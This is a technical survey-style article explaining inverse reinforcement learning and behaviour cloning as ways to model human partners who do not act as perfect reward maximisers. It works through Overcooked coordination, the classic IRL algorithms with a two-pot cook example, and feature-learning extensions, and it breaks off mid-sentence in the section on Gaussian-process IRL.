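# Inverse reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning as models of a human partner who does not maximise a reward

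## What a partner model is and how one is learned

A partner model is a function that predicts a person's next action from the person's situation. An artificial agent needs one whenever the result of its action depends on what somebody else does, as when a car merges into traffic, a robot hands over a tool, or a program plays one side of a two-player game. In their survey *Modeling Human Behavior*, Fuchs, Passarella and Conti (2022) list such models among the things agents will need to work in teams with people, because a teammate has to anticipate what the others will do.

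Researchers usually learn these models from recordings of people, using one of two main methods. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) searches for a reward that the recorded actions appear to maximise, and predicts that the person will go on maximising it. Behaviour cloning (BC) learns which actions people take in which situations, without inferring a reward. IRL requires the person to be at least roughly a maximiser, whereas BC has other requirements but not this one. How much this difference matters depends on how people depart from maximising, which they do in quite different ways.

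### A kitchen for two

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a small test environment from the video game *Overcooked*. Two players sharing a kitchen put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, tip the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every time step, each player picks one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact" with whatever is in front of them.

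Formally, such a task is a two-player Markov decision process, a decision problem in which the next state depends only on the current state and the players' current actions. It has five parts. The first is a set of states *S*, each of which specifies the positions of both players and the contents of every pot and counter. The next two are a set of actions *H* for the person and a set *A* for the agent. In the kitchen each has six actions, which makes 36 combinations per step. The fourth is a transition function T(s′ | s, h, a), which gives the probability that state s′ follows state s when the person does h and the agent does a. The fifth is a reward function R(s), which gives a single number that both players receive. The task is cooperative because they share this reward.

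A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. π(h | s) denotes the person's policy and ρ(a | s) the agent's. A person holding an onion in front of an empty pot will nearly always drop it in, so in that state π gives "interact" a probability near 1. A partner model is an estimate of π. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, often with a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A team that delivers one soup at step 60 and another at step 100 earns a return of 40 without discounting and about 18 with γ = 0.99.

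A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and the actions a person took in them. A game between two people yields two demonstrations, one for each player. A feature is a measured property of a state or action, such as the player's distance to the nearest dish or the number of onions in a pot. Features help because the exact arrangement of players, pots and onions seldom recurs, but a player is often two steps from the nearest onion.

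The best response to a partner is the policy that earns the highest expected return alongside that partner's policy. An agent that has π can treat the person as part of the kitchen, by averaging the transition function over what the person might do:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_h π(h | s) · T(s′ | s, h, a)

This leaves an ordinary one-player problem with transitions P and reward R, which standard reinforcement learning can handle. Carroll and colleagues train an agent this way, with a learned model in place of the true π. Any error in the model carries over into P, so the agent plans with transitions that differ from those in the real kitchen.

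In their example of this, the person stands close to a dish dispenser and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still lacks an onion. The layout makes the person better placed to add onions and the agent better placed to deliver soups, so in the optimal plan the person turns round for an onion while the agent fetches a dish. But an onlooker could guess that the person is going for a dish. An agent that models its partner as an optimal player still predicts the turn and keeps walking towards its own dish dispenser. Both players are then after a dish for the same soup, and neither is filling the pot. The agent's best response to this person was probably to fill it.

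### Why a wrong prediction hurts in cooperation

Agents that never played against humans in training have done very well against human experts at Go, Dota and StarCraft. They learned largely by self-play, in which copies of the agent act as the other players. They therefore implicitly model the other player as a copy of themselves, but people do not play like these copies. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this mismatch did so little harm because the games are competitive, and they illustrate this with two small game trees. In each tree, the agent chooses left or right, and then the person chooses left or right.

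In the competitive tree, the person wants to keep the agent's payoff low. The agent plans for the worst case and goes right, expecting the person to go left and leave it with 3. The person mistakenly goes right instead, so the agent gets 7.

In the cooperative tree, both players get the same payoff. The agent goes left because the best outcome, worth 8, is on that side and a good partner would try to reach it. The person makes a mistake here too, and both get 1, the lowest payoff in the tree.

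The asymmetry doesn't depend on these numbers. In the competitive game, the agent chooses the action that gives it the highest minimum payoff across the person's possible replies. It expected 3, and no reply could have given it less. In the cooperative game, an agent that counts on an optimal partner chooses the action with the highest maximum payoff instead. It expected 8, which was the most it could get, so a mistake by the person could only lower the payoff.

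The agent lacked an estimate of how likely the person was to err. The original cooperative tree has no safe move, but suppose it had one worth 5 whatever the person does. If the person errs with probability p, going left is worth 8(1 − p) + p on average, or 8 − 7p, which is less than 5 once p exceeds 3/7, about 43%. An agent with a decent estimate of p will choose well between the two moves, however badly the person plays.

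Human-AI teams have also done well in Dota and Capture the Flag, which looks like evidence against this. Carroll and colleagues conjecture that those teams may have succeeded more through the agents' individual ability than through coordination. They therefore built a simulated kitchen in which it is hard to do well without coordination.

### What each method takes in and returns

Inverse reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning both come from work on getting machines to perform a task the way an expert does. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) warns that imitation may give poor results if the expert is suboptimal or inconsistent. A partner model, however, should predict the person's mistakes, so leaving them out makes the model worse.

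Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. It also needs a choice rule, which is an assumption about how the person's reward leads to their actions. Without one, the actions are no evidence about the reward. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018), in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, give the usual assumption that the demonstrations are at least approximately optimal for the reward. To predict an action, the designer uses the choice rule to derive a policy from the recovered reward. The demonstrations alone do not determine the reward, because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Each algorithm therefore needs a further principle for choosing among these reward functions.

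BC takes the same demonstrations, split into pairs of a state and the action the person took there, and returns a policy. It fits the policy by ordinary supervised learning, the way a program learns to label photographs from labelled examples. In the kitchen, the input is a description of the state and the output is a probability for each of the six actions. BC uses no reward and no theory of why the person acted, but it does rely on new states resembling the recorded ones.

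Gammelli and colleagues compare behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning using the example of a driver trying to cross a city as fast as possible. A cloned policy may include a rule to turn right at a particular intersection, which doesn't help at an intersection the driver never visited. A reward recovered from the same routes might favour roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can use that anywhere on the map. This is an advantage if the driver chose roads for such reasons, but if the driver just followed a familiar route, the planner will base new routes on a preference the driver never had.

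Osa and colleagues choose between inverse reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning by asking which gives the more compact description of the behaviour. They suggest that the goal is often the shorter description when the behaviour involves deliberate, long-range planning. In many other cases, a direct mapping from features to actions is shorter.

### Three meanings of "not an optimiser"

The mildest meaning is that the person has a goal, pursues it sensibly and sometimes slips. A common choice rule for this case is Boltzmann rationality, under which better options are exponentially more likely. If Q(s, h) is the return the person can expect after action h in state s, then

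probability of h in s ∝ exp(β · Q(s, h))

The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows it approaches exact maximisation. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the better one has a probability of 73% at β = 1 and 95% at β = 3. The person's mistakes follow no pattern except that those that lose more value are rarer. For any β above zero, the best action in a state is still the most likely one.

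A person can also have a goal but make the same mistake every time a situation recurs. For example, a player might always go for the dish (worth 1) when an onion would be worth 2. With these values, the Boltzmann rule can never make the dish more likely than the onion. Its best fit is β = 0, which gives each option a probability of one half, even though the player is perfectly predictable. More recordings don't help, because the mistake never averages out.

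*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) presents a model of people who do not maximise a reward. The model starts with a prior over whole policies and uses Bayesian inference to update it from one person's actions during a single episode, so it can learn to predict mistakes that the person repeats. In the paper's tests, it predicted people as well as imitation-based models did, from far less data. This suggests that people can maximise a reward poorly but still closely enough for the reward to be a useful starting point for a model.

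The third meaning is the most difficult for IRL, because some behaviour follows habit, convention or adaptation to the partner and fits no fixed reward of the form the method assumes. For example, artificial agents trained together on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, developed a convention that the hint "red" or "yellow" means the newest card is playable. The hint is useful only if the partner reads it the same way, so a reward that depends on the state of the cards alone cannot account for it.

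People who adapt to their partner are also hard to model. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn, during an episode, which route an inflexible agent would stick to, and keep out of its way. Someone who learns like this may act differently early and late in the episode, even when the state is otherwise the same. No fixed policy over kitchen states can reproduce that change, however the policy was learned. The cloned model in the kitchen is also fixed, which its designers list as a limitation.

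An agent also cannot assume that people have finished adapting. Carroll and colleagues contrast their work with that of Lerer and Peysakhovich, who assumed that the players had settled into an equilibrium, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the others. Under that assumption, an agent could join in by playing its part in the equilibrium. But people who play suboptimally may not have reached one.

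The qualification "of the form the method assumes" matters because, for any fixed policy, there is some reward that the policy maximises. For example, if a player gets one point for each action that agrees with their own habit and nothing for any other, the player is a perfect maximiser. But this reward only restates the policy, so it gives no guidance in states where nobody has recorded the habit, and IRL that stops there is a less direct form of behaviour cloning. The claim that a person maximises a reward has content only if the possible rewards are restricted, for instance to functions of the current state or to weighted sums of a few features.

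### The task's reward and the person's reward

The kitchen task involves two rewards that are easy to confuse. The designers wrote the task's reward, 20 points per soup, and the agent has it from the start. The reward that would explain the person's actions is a different function, which may include a dislike of walking, a wish not to bump into anyone, or something odder. IRL with a free choice of reward could explain the dish-first player by a fondness for dishes. That explanation predicts the player's next action correctly in the same kitchen. But if the player is actually heading for whatever is nearest, the prediction fails when the dish and onion dispensers are swapped.

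An agent that plans a best response scores its plans with the task's reward and uses the person's inferred reward, if it uses one, only to predict what the person will do. If it adopted the inferred reward as its own goal, it would start collecting dishes itself. Behaviour cloning avoids this mistake because it infers no reward for the person, so the task's reward is the only one the agent has.

In other settings only the person knows the team's goal, so the agent must also infer the task's reward from the person's behaviour. A wrong choice rule then distorts both the agent's prediction of the person and its estimate of the team's goal.

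## How the classic methods infer a reward from behaviour

Five methods from 2000 to 2008 form the basis of inverse reinforcement learning. They differ in the choice rule they assume and in how they pick one of the many rewards that fit the same behaviour. To compare them, suppose a cook carrying onions can use a pot 2 steps away or an equally good one 5 steps away. In 10 recorded trips, the cook uses the near pot 8 times and the far pot twice, walking 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 steps on average. Distance is the only feature, so the reward for a trip is −c times its length, and the only unknown is c, the penalty per step.

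All five methods treat the person as the sole decision-maker. To apply them to one player in a shared kitchen, a modeller has to include the agent's behaviour in the transition function, just as the agent includes the person's behaviour when it plans a best response. This assumes that the person knows roughly what the agent will do.

### Why a reward of zero fits any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out to extract a reward from "observed, optimal behavior". A policy π is optimal if in no state another action would lead to a better future. To turn this into a formula, let R be the list of rewards, one for each state, and let P_π hold the transition probabilities when the person follows π. The expected return from each state is then V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. If P_h holds the transition probabilities when the person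 does h instead, π is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_h)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action h

Each row of this inequality takes one state and compares the expected value after the person's usual action with the expected value after h. By requiring every row to hold, the method assumes that the person maximises reward.

If R is equal in every state, such as zero everywhere, every row becomes 0 ≥ 0 and the inequality holds for any policy. The inequality therefore narrows down the possible rewards but never excludes these useless ones.

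Ng and Russell add a preference for rewards that clearly separate the observed policy from the alternatives. In each state, they take the gap between the value after the person's action and the value after the next best action. The method then solves a linear programme, an optimisation problem in which the constraints and the objective are linear or can be rewritten that way:

maximise Σ_s gap(s) − λ Σ_s |R(s)|

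subject to the inequality above and to |R(s)| ≤ R_max. A reward of zero scores 0 here, and a reward that produces large gaps scores more. The term with λ favours simple rewards, which are zero in most states. Ng and Russell call these preferences heuristics, and nothing in the recorded behaviour supports them.

A small example shows how much the inferred reward depends on R_max and λ. Suppose a player at a junction always walks to the dish dispenser rather than the onion dispenser, and stays there. With γ = 0.9, a reward received at every step adds up to 10 times its size, so the junction contributes 10 × (R(dish) − R(onion)) to the objective. If R_max is 1 and λ is below 10, the programme returns 1 for the dish dispenser and −1 for the onion dispenser. If λ is above 10, it returns zero for both. The player's behaviour establishes only that the dish dispenser is at least as good as the onion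 dispenser, while R_max and λ determine the sizes of the rewards.

The cook with two pots is harder to fit. An exact maximiser uses both pots only if they are equally good, so −2c = −5c and the only cost that fits is c = 0. That value is useless because it does not explain why the cook plainly prefers the near pot. A usable method has to allow for the two long walks.

### Matching what the person accumulates

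*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes only that the expert is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise a reward. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). In its highway driving example, the features might include colliding with another car and driving in the middle lane, and the weights represent how the driver trades them off.

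The method works with feature expectations, the discounted totals of the features that a policy accumulates:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

The expected return of π is w · μ(π), so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same return, whatever the weights w are. A learner that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore performs as well as the expert without knowing the expert's reward. If their feature expectations are within a distance ε of each other, their returns differ by at most ε for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1.

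The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and estimates the expert's totals by averaging over the demonstrations. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Find the weights, with length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
2. Stop if t is at most ε.
3. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to compute the optimal policy for these weights, and add it to the list.

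Zero weights always give a margin of zero, so the algorithm does not choose them if any other weights separate the expert from the policies on the list. When the algorithm stops, the designer can inspect the policies and pick one, or mix them so that the average totals come as close as possible to the expert's. A learner that uses the mixture draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it until the episode ends.

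For the cook, suppose the initial policy always uses the far pot. The cook walks less than this policy does, so the first weights penalise walking, and the optimal policy under those weights always uses the near pot. The two policies on the list take 5 and 2 steps, and the cook's average of 2.6 lies between them. No cost per step gives the cook a higher reward than both policies, so the widest margin is zero and the algorithm stops. Its mixture uses the near-pot policy 80% of the time and the far-pot policy 20% of the time, which gives an average of 2.6 steps.

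The mixture matches the totals perfectly, but it is a strange model of a person. The far-pot policy is optimal only for somebody who enjoys walking. Because the policy is drawn once per episode, the mixture also implies that a cook who starts at the far pot will use it for the whole episode, even if the real cook switches back and forth. Abbeel and Ng say that the algorithm may not recover the true reward. Their guarantee covers performance, which is what an apprentice needs, but a partner model has to predict the next action correctly.

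The guarantee is also expensive if taken literally. With k features, it suffices to record

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations for the result to hold with probability 1 − δ. For 5 features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 5% of the highest possible return and 95% confidence, that comes to about 21,000 demonstrations. Fewer may well do, since the bound covers the worst case. In one set of experiments, Abbeel and Ng used a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which 30% of moves failed and went in a random direction. The demonstrator there was the optimal policy for the hidden reward, so the tests did not include an expert who tries and falls short.

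### Making the demonstrated path win by a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, do not assume that the person has a reward. They look for reward weights under which a planner's best path resembles the demonstration, and they describe their method as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". But the planner always takes the path with the highest reward under the learned weights, so a partner model built this way treats the person as an exact maximiser of the learned reward.

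Let f(y) be the feature totals along a path y, and let yᵢ be the path in demonstration i. The loss Lᵢ(y) measures how far y departs from yᵢ, for example by counting the states on y that the person did not visit. The method solves

minimise (λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ ζᵢ

subject to w · f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ w · f(y) + Lᵢ(y) for every path y

Each demonstrated path must have a higher reward than every alternative, by a margin (the loss) that is larger for alternatives that differ more from it. The slack ζᵢ allows violations of this constraint but penalises them. With zero weights, all paths have the same reward, so the slack must be as large as the largest loss, and the resulting penalty makes the zero reward a poor solution.

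In the cook example, the loss is 1 for choosing the other pot. A trip to the near pot needs no slack once c reaches 1/3, because the 3 saved steps are then worth at least 1. A trip to the far pot needs a slack of 1 + 3c, which grows with c. Averaged over the ten trips, the slack falls from 1 at c = 0 to 0.4 at c = 1/3, and then rises again, so the fitted cost is c = 1/3 as long as λ is small. A planner with this cost uses the near pot every time, so it is right in 8 cases out of 10 and gives the other 2 a probability of zero. A cook who used the near pot in 9 cases, or in 6, would also get a cost of 1/3. The fitted cost therefore doesn't show how often the cook uses each pot, which would be useful to an agent deciding whether it can safely block the way to the far pot.

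Ratliff and colleagues fit the weights by repeatedly running a fast planner on the current reward with the loss added, then shifting the weights according to the difference in feature totals between the demonstration and the planner's path. In one experiment, the features came from the colours of a satellite image. After a single example path along a road, the planner followed roads in a part of the map it had not seen, and after one through woodland, it kept to the trees there.

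A second experiment, on laser data from a helicopter, compared the planner with learned costs to a classifier that resembles behaviour cloning. The classifier learned to choose the next step from nearby features and the distance and direction to the goal. It typically got 70% to 85% of the steps right, but its paths matched the examples poorly, while the planner's often matched them well. This is early evidence for inferring a reward, though the setting suited that approach because a teacher had chosen the paths to illustrate a rule, such as avoiding buildings and grass. Ratliff and colleagues also found it hard to design good features for the classifier.

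### Treating actions as noisy evidence

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not settle on a single reward. They start with a prior distribution over rewards and update it with each recorded action. The choice rule is Boltzmann rationality, with α in place of β. The value of an action is Q*, the return from taking it now and acting optimally ever after. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior probability of a reward R, given the recorded actions h₁, h₂, … in states s₁, s₂, …, is

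P(R | demonstration) ∝ P(R) · P(h₁ | s₁, R) · P(h₂ | s₂, R) · …

Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume that the person tries to maximise the total reward and does not, for example, try things out to explore. They also assume that the person's policy stays the same over time and does not depend on earlier events. The players in the *Overcooked* kitchen who learned their partner's route during an episode violate this second assumption.

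A reward of zero is still possible in this method, but it makes all actions equally likely, so evidence of a preference counts against it. With α = 1, the cook's ten trips have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, if c = 0, and 0.8⁸ × 0.2², or about 0.0067, if c makes the near pot 80% likely. The trips are about 7 times more likely with the second cost. If the cook had made 80 of 100 trips to the near pot, the ratio would be over 200 million.

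The prior helps to choose among the rewards that could explain the behaviour, as the heuristics do in the linear programme, and the modeller can adapt it to the task. A prior concentrated around zero suits tasks in which most states carry no reward, and one with peaks at both extremes suits tasks with a few goal states. Ramachandran and Amir prove that Ng and Russell's method is a special case of theirs. If the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, the linear programme returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which peaks sharply at zero.

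The exact posterior is intractable for most problems, so the algorithm draws samples from it. It takes small random steps through the space of rewards and accepts each step with a probability that depends on how probable the new reward is relative to the current one. To save time, it solves the decision problem again only when a step changes the optimal policy. For apprenticeship, the best single choice is the optimal policy for the average of the sampled rewards. A partner model could instead average the action probabilities predicted from each sample, so that its predictions reflect uncertainty about the person's reward.

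In the tests, simulated agents acted in random decision problems with 10 to 1,000 states. One agent had learned by trial and error without reaching the optimal policy. Another maximised its reward over a limited number of steps ahead, so its short-sighted errors recurred in the same situations. From both agents' behaviour, the Bayesian method recovered rewards substantially closer to the true ones than the linear programme did. This is encouraging for learning from imperfect demonstrators, but these agents were designed to be fairly close to optimal, and none was human. The only application to people is a suggestion that a poker program could learn what its suboptimal human opponents value, such as certain hands.

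### The maximum-entropy fit, worked through

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also arrive at an exponential choice rule, but they derive it from matching feature totals. In an extended abstract with the same title, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey object that Abbeel and Ng's approach does not settle which reward or which distribution over behaviour to choose, since many rewards make a given policy optimal and many distributions produce the same feature totals. They also expect maximum-margin planning to do badly when no single policy is much better than the rest, as often happens with noisy demonstrations.

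Their solution is to choose, among all probability distributions over trajectories that reproduce the observed totals, the one with the highest entropy. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, so this choice adds as little as possible to what the totals imply. If p(ξ) is the probability of trajectory ξ and f(ξ) its feature totals, the problem is to

maximise −Σ p(ξ) log p(ξ) subject to Σ p(ξ) f(ξ) = observed average totals

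When actions have certain outcomes, the solution has the form

p(ξ) = exp(w · f(ξ)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The derivation began without a maximising person, but it ends in Boltzmann rationality applied to whole trajectories, with β absorbed into the weights. The formula is equivalent to a standard model in economics, in which a fully rational person maximises a reward that includes random shocks the observer cannot see. The same numbers can therefore stand for a person who errs or for one who has private reasons.

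Finding the weights means climbing the likelihood of the demonstrations. Its slope with respect to each weight, per demonstration, is

observed feature total − expected feature total under the current weights

If the model's paths are longer than the person's, the update lowers the weight on distance, which penalises walking more. In *Lecture 23 Summary*, Gharooni (2025) notes that the log-likelihood is concave, so gradient ascent cannot get stuck at a local maximum below the global one.

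For the cook, the weight on distance is −c, and the model's probability of using the near pot is

exp(−2c) / (exp(−2c) + exp(−5c)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−3c))

The fit can start at c = 0, where the two pots are equally likely and the expected distance is 3.5 steps. The slope is then 2.6 − 3.5 = −0.9. If each update changes the weight by 0.3 times the slope, the fit proceeds as follows:

| Cost per step | Probability of near pot | Expected distance | Observed minus expected |
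|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.50 | −0.90 |
| 0.27 | 69% | 2.92 | −0.32 |
| 0.37 | 75% | 2.75 | −0.15 |
| 0.41 | 77% | 2.68 | −0.08 |
| 0.46 (end of the fit) | 80% | 2.60 | 0 |

In this case we can also solve for c directly. A probability of 80% makes the near pot 4 times as likely as the far one, so exp(3c) = 4 and c = ln(4)/3, or about 0.46. A cost of zero no longer fits, because under this choice rule the cook would then pick pots at random.

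One fitted number can always match one observed frequency, so the match is no evidence that the cook minds walking. The model makes new predictions only for other kitchens. It predicts that the cook will choose the nearer pot 61% of the time when the pots are 3 and 4 steps away, and 94% of the time when they are 2 and 8 steps away. These predictions could be well off if the cook went to the far pot for a reason unrelated to distance, such as a better view of the counter. The value 0.46 also doesn't measure how much the cook dislikes walking in absolute terms, because a cook who minded each step half as much but chose twice as reliably would behave identically.

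Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to real people on a larger scale. They used over 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh to learn how features such as road type and number of lanes contribute to the cost of a road segment. The model recommends routes that use some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (2009), from the same group, proposed the method as a general way of modelling human decisions and extended it to actions with uncertain outcomes.

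### When outcomes are partly luck

The maximum-entropy model of 2008 handled uncertain outcomes approximately, by multiplying the exponential weight of each trajectory by the probability of its random events. Suppose a player can carry a soup by a safe route with a reward of 1, or take a slippery shortcut that earns 3 half the time and loses 3 otherwise. The shortcut's average reward is 0, but its weight is ½e³ + ½e⁻³, or about 10.1, compared with e¹, or about 2.7, for the safe route. The model therefore predicts the shortcut with a probability of 79%, as if the player could control whether they slip.

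Ziebart and co-workers removed this fault in 2010 with maximum causal entropy. The causal form counts only the randomness in the person's actions, given what the person knows at the moment of acting. Its solution is a pair of equations, which a program solves backwards from the end of the task, and a policy that follows from them:

Q(s, h) = R(s, h) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, h) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ_h exp Q(s, h)

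π(h | s) = exp(Q(s, h) − V(s))

The first equation averages over chance outcomes before the exponential is applied. The shortcut then has a Q of 0 and the safe route a Q of 1, so the predicted probability of the shortcut falls to 27%. The second equation is a soft version of the maximum over actions, and comes close to the true maximum when one action is far better than the others. It also builds noisy later choices into Q, whereas the Q* in Ramachandran and Amir's rule is calculated for optimal choices after the current action. The weights still follow from the difference between observed and expected feature totals, and in the two-pot kitchen, where nothing is random, the answer is again 0.46.

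Even the causal form does not identify a unique reward if the reward can take any value in any state. For example, adding a bonus for stepping up to a pot and subtracting the same amount on leaving changes no decision (with discounting, the amount subtracted has to be slightly larger). Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, identify exactly which rewards produce the same policy under this kind of choice rule. They also show that demonstrations of the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can resolve the ambiguity. This is a reason to record people in several kitchens when building a partner model. However, the result assumes that the choice rule is known, and if a person's choice rule is unknown, many more rewards could explain their behaviour.

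### Rewards for types of partner

A robot rarely has enough recordings of a new colleague to infer their reward from scratch. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) therefore assume that people follow a small number of strategies. Their system sorts earlier demonstrations into types and infers a reward for each, so it only has to identify the new person's type.

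The demonstrations are sequences in which human and robot actions alternate. Each type is described by a table that gives the probability of one action following another. The program starts with random tables. It then assigns each sequence to the table that makes it most likely, recalculates each table from its assigned sequences, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. To choose the number of types, it tries every number from 2 to 10, with 20 runs each, and scores each result by how well it fits, minus a penalty for each extra table. Because the range starts at 2, the result could not have been that everybody works the same way.

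For each type, Nikolaidis and colleagues run Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on that type's sequences and use the average of the weights from the second half of the iterations as the reward. The algorithm's original guarantee covers only the policies, so it does not extend to this average.

The inferred reward is also unusual because it expresses what the person would like the robot to do, and the robot adopts it as its own objective. The model represents the person's own actions through transition and observation probabilities, with no reward to explain them. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore identifies the team's goal here but does not predict what the partner will do.

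The robot plans with a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a decision problem in which it sees part of the state (the progress of the task) but has to infer the rest (the person's type). It keeps a probability for each type and updates it as evidence comes in. Suppose a person who wants the robot to drill at once demonstrates this after 90% of screw placements, and a person of the other type after 10%. Starting from even odds, one such demonstration raises the probability of the first type to 90%, and a second raises it to nearly 99%. If drilling at once has a reward of 1 with the first type and −2 with the other, and waiting has a reward of 0, drilling has the higher expected reward when the first type is more than two-thirds likely. The full planner also takes into account that waiting may reveal more about the person.

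In the experiment, 18 people each worked with a small industrial robot. The person placed screws in three positions, and the robot's job was to drill each one. In a training phase, they switched roles so the person could show how they wanted the drilling done. Each person gave 3 demonstrations, for a total of 54. Nikolaidis and colleagues trained on 17 people and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for each person.

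The program found two types every time. "Safe" workers wanted the robot to wait until all the screws were in place, and "efficient" workers wanted it to drill each screw as soon as it was placed. On average, the program's classification matched a human expert's in 96.5% of cases. Nikolaidis and colleagues attribute this agreement to the clear separation between the two groups, so a task with more gradual differences in style would be a harder test.

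They then compared the robot's policy with one from cross-training, an earlier method in which the robot learns a separate model from each person's own demonstrations. During the real task, most people placed the screws in the same order as before, so there was little chance to see how the robot would handle deviations. The comparison therefore used simulated people, who placed a random screw with probability ε and otherwise repeated the real person's action, with 100 runs per person. Without deviations, the two methods earned similar rewards. As ε rose, cross-training did worse because the task reached states that the person had never demonstrated, while the rewards of the policy based on types stayed steady. That policy also performed about as well as a model for which an expert had sorted the people and written the rewards by hand.

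The gain came from pooling, because a reward learned from all workers of the same type covers states that any one of them may have missed. But the simulated deviations were random and affected only the order of the screws, which did not determine a worker's type. A worker who deviated from the pattern systematically, or who wanted safe drilling for some screws and efficient drilling for others, would have fit neither type.

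In another demonstration, the robot had to identify the person's type during the task. It held a large box while a person refinished two of the box's sides, and had to turn the box to suit the side the person wanted to start with. Data from 6 people yielded two types, left side first and right side first. The robot tracked the person's hand position and updated its estimate of the type using probabilities the researchers had set manually. In the run they describe, the worker first moved to the right, and the estimate shifted towards right side first, but the robot kept the box still. The worker then walked to the left, and once confidence in the estimate was high enough, the robot moved the box to the left and turned it.

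## Learning the features together with the reward

Most of the classic methods score a state by a weighted sum of features that the designer chooses in advance. They cannot learn that a person cares about something outside those features. Suppose the cook's two walks to the far pot happened on the only two trips when the other player was standing at the near pot. With distance as the only feature, maximum-entropy IRL still learns a penalty of 0.46 per step and predicts the far pot 20% of the time wherever the other player is, so the cook's courtesy looks like noise. With a second feature that marks an occupied pot, the model can predict all ten trips. An agent working in the same kitchen needs that second feature, because the agent is the one occupying the pot.

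A weighted sum can also fail even when the features cover everything the player responds to. A player may like to be near the dish dispenser when a soup is ready and not care otherwise. If "near the dispenser" and "soup ready" are separate features, their weights add up, so being near the dispenser adds the same amount to the reward whether or not a soup is ready. Representing this preference requires a further feature that is true only when both of these are.

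### Adding features where the planner goes wrong

Ratliff, Bradley and colleagues (2007), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, extended maximum margin planning so that it builds new features out of simple ones. The designer supplies the demonstrations, a planner and some base features, such as the brightness of each point in an aerial photograph. The program then repeats four steps:

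1. Fit the weights of the current features, and let the planner find its best path under the resulting costs (with the loss added, as before).
2. Collect the base features of the places on the planner's path, which should cost more, and of those on the person's path, which should cost less.
3. Train a small classifier or regression tree to tell the two groups apart.
4. Apply it to every point on the map, and add its output as a new feature.

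In one test, people drew paths on aerial images, and the base features were the greyscale image, five blurred copies of it and a constant. With these features, the linear method learned almost uniform costs, so its planner went nearly straight to the goal. The first feature that the boosted method built was largely a road detector, and the method's paths on a new image matched the human ones well. The boosted method also did better than a version of the linear method that had extra features designed by engineers for these images.

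A second test used 301 examples from an experienced operator driving a large robot off-road by remote control. After a few rounds, the learned costs matched the operator's paths better than a system that engineers had tuned over weeks of field testing, although the learner started from the engineers' feature maps.

The method treats every difference between the planner's path and the person's as a sign that the features are incomplete. In the driving test, Ratliff and colleagues assumed that the operator's next 10 metres of driving followed the intended path. If the operator swerved by mistake, the program would therefore search for a terrain feature that made the swerve worthwhile.

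*Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2010) starts from a large collection of yes-or-no component features and combines them with "and" and "not". In each round, the algorithm first looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated actions optimal while staying as close as possible to a weighted sum of the current features. It then fits a regression tree to this reward, with component features as the questions at the branches. Each leaf corresponds to a combination of answers, such as "fast, and near a police car", and the leaves become the features for the next round.

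Levine and colleagues compared the methods on a simulated highway, where one expert liked to drive fast but not in the right-hand lane. The reward with constructed features mispredicted 22.9% of this expert's actions, compared with 27.0% for maximum margin planning, 27.2% for its boosted version and 38.6% for Abbeel and Ng's method. The differences in driving behaviour were larger. The expert's average speed was 2.41 and the constructed reward led to 2.31, while both margin methods soon slowed to the minimum speed of 1. Levine and colleagues explain that irrelevant features overwhelmed the boosted method, which compares only two paths at a time and cannot discard features.

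For a partner model, though, the 22.9% matters more. Even when the demonstrator followed an optimal policy, a reward that captured the driving style mispredicted more than one action in five.

### Weighing a new feature against a slip

The algorithm of 2010 requires the demonstrations to be optimal, so it has to find a reason for every action. The next year, Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), replaced this requirement with the noisy choice rule of maximum causal entropy. They model the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. If x and y are the feature values of two states, the similarity of their rewards is

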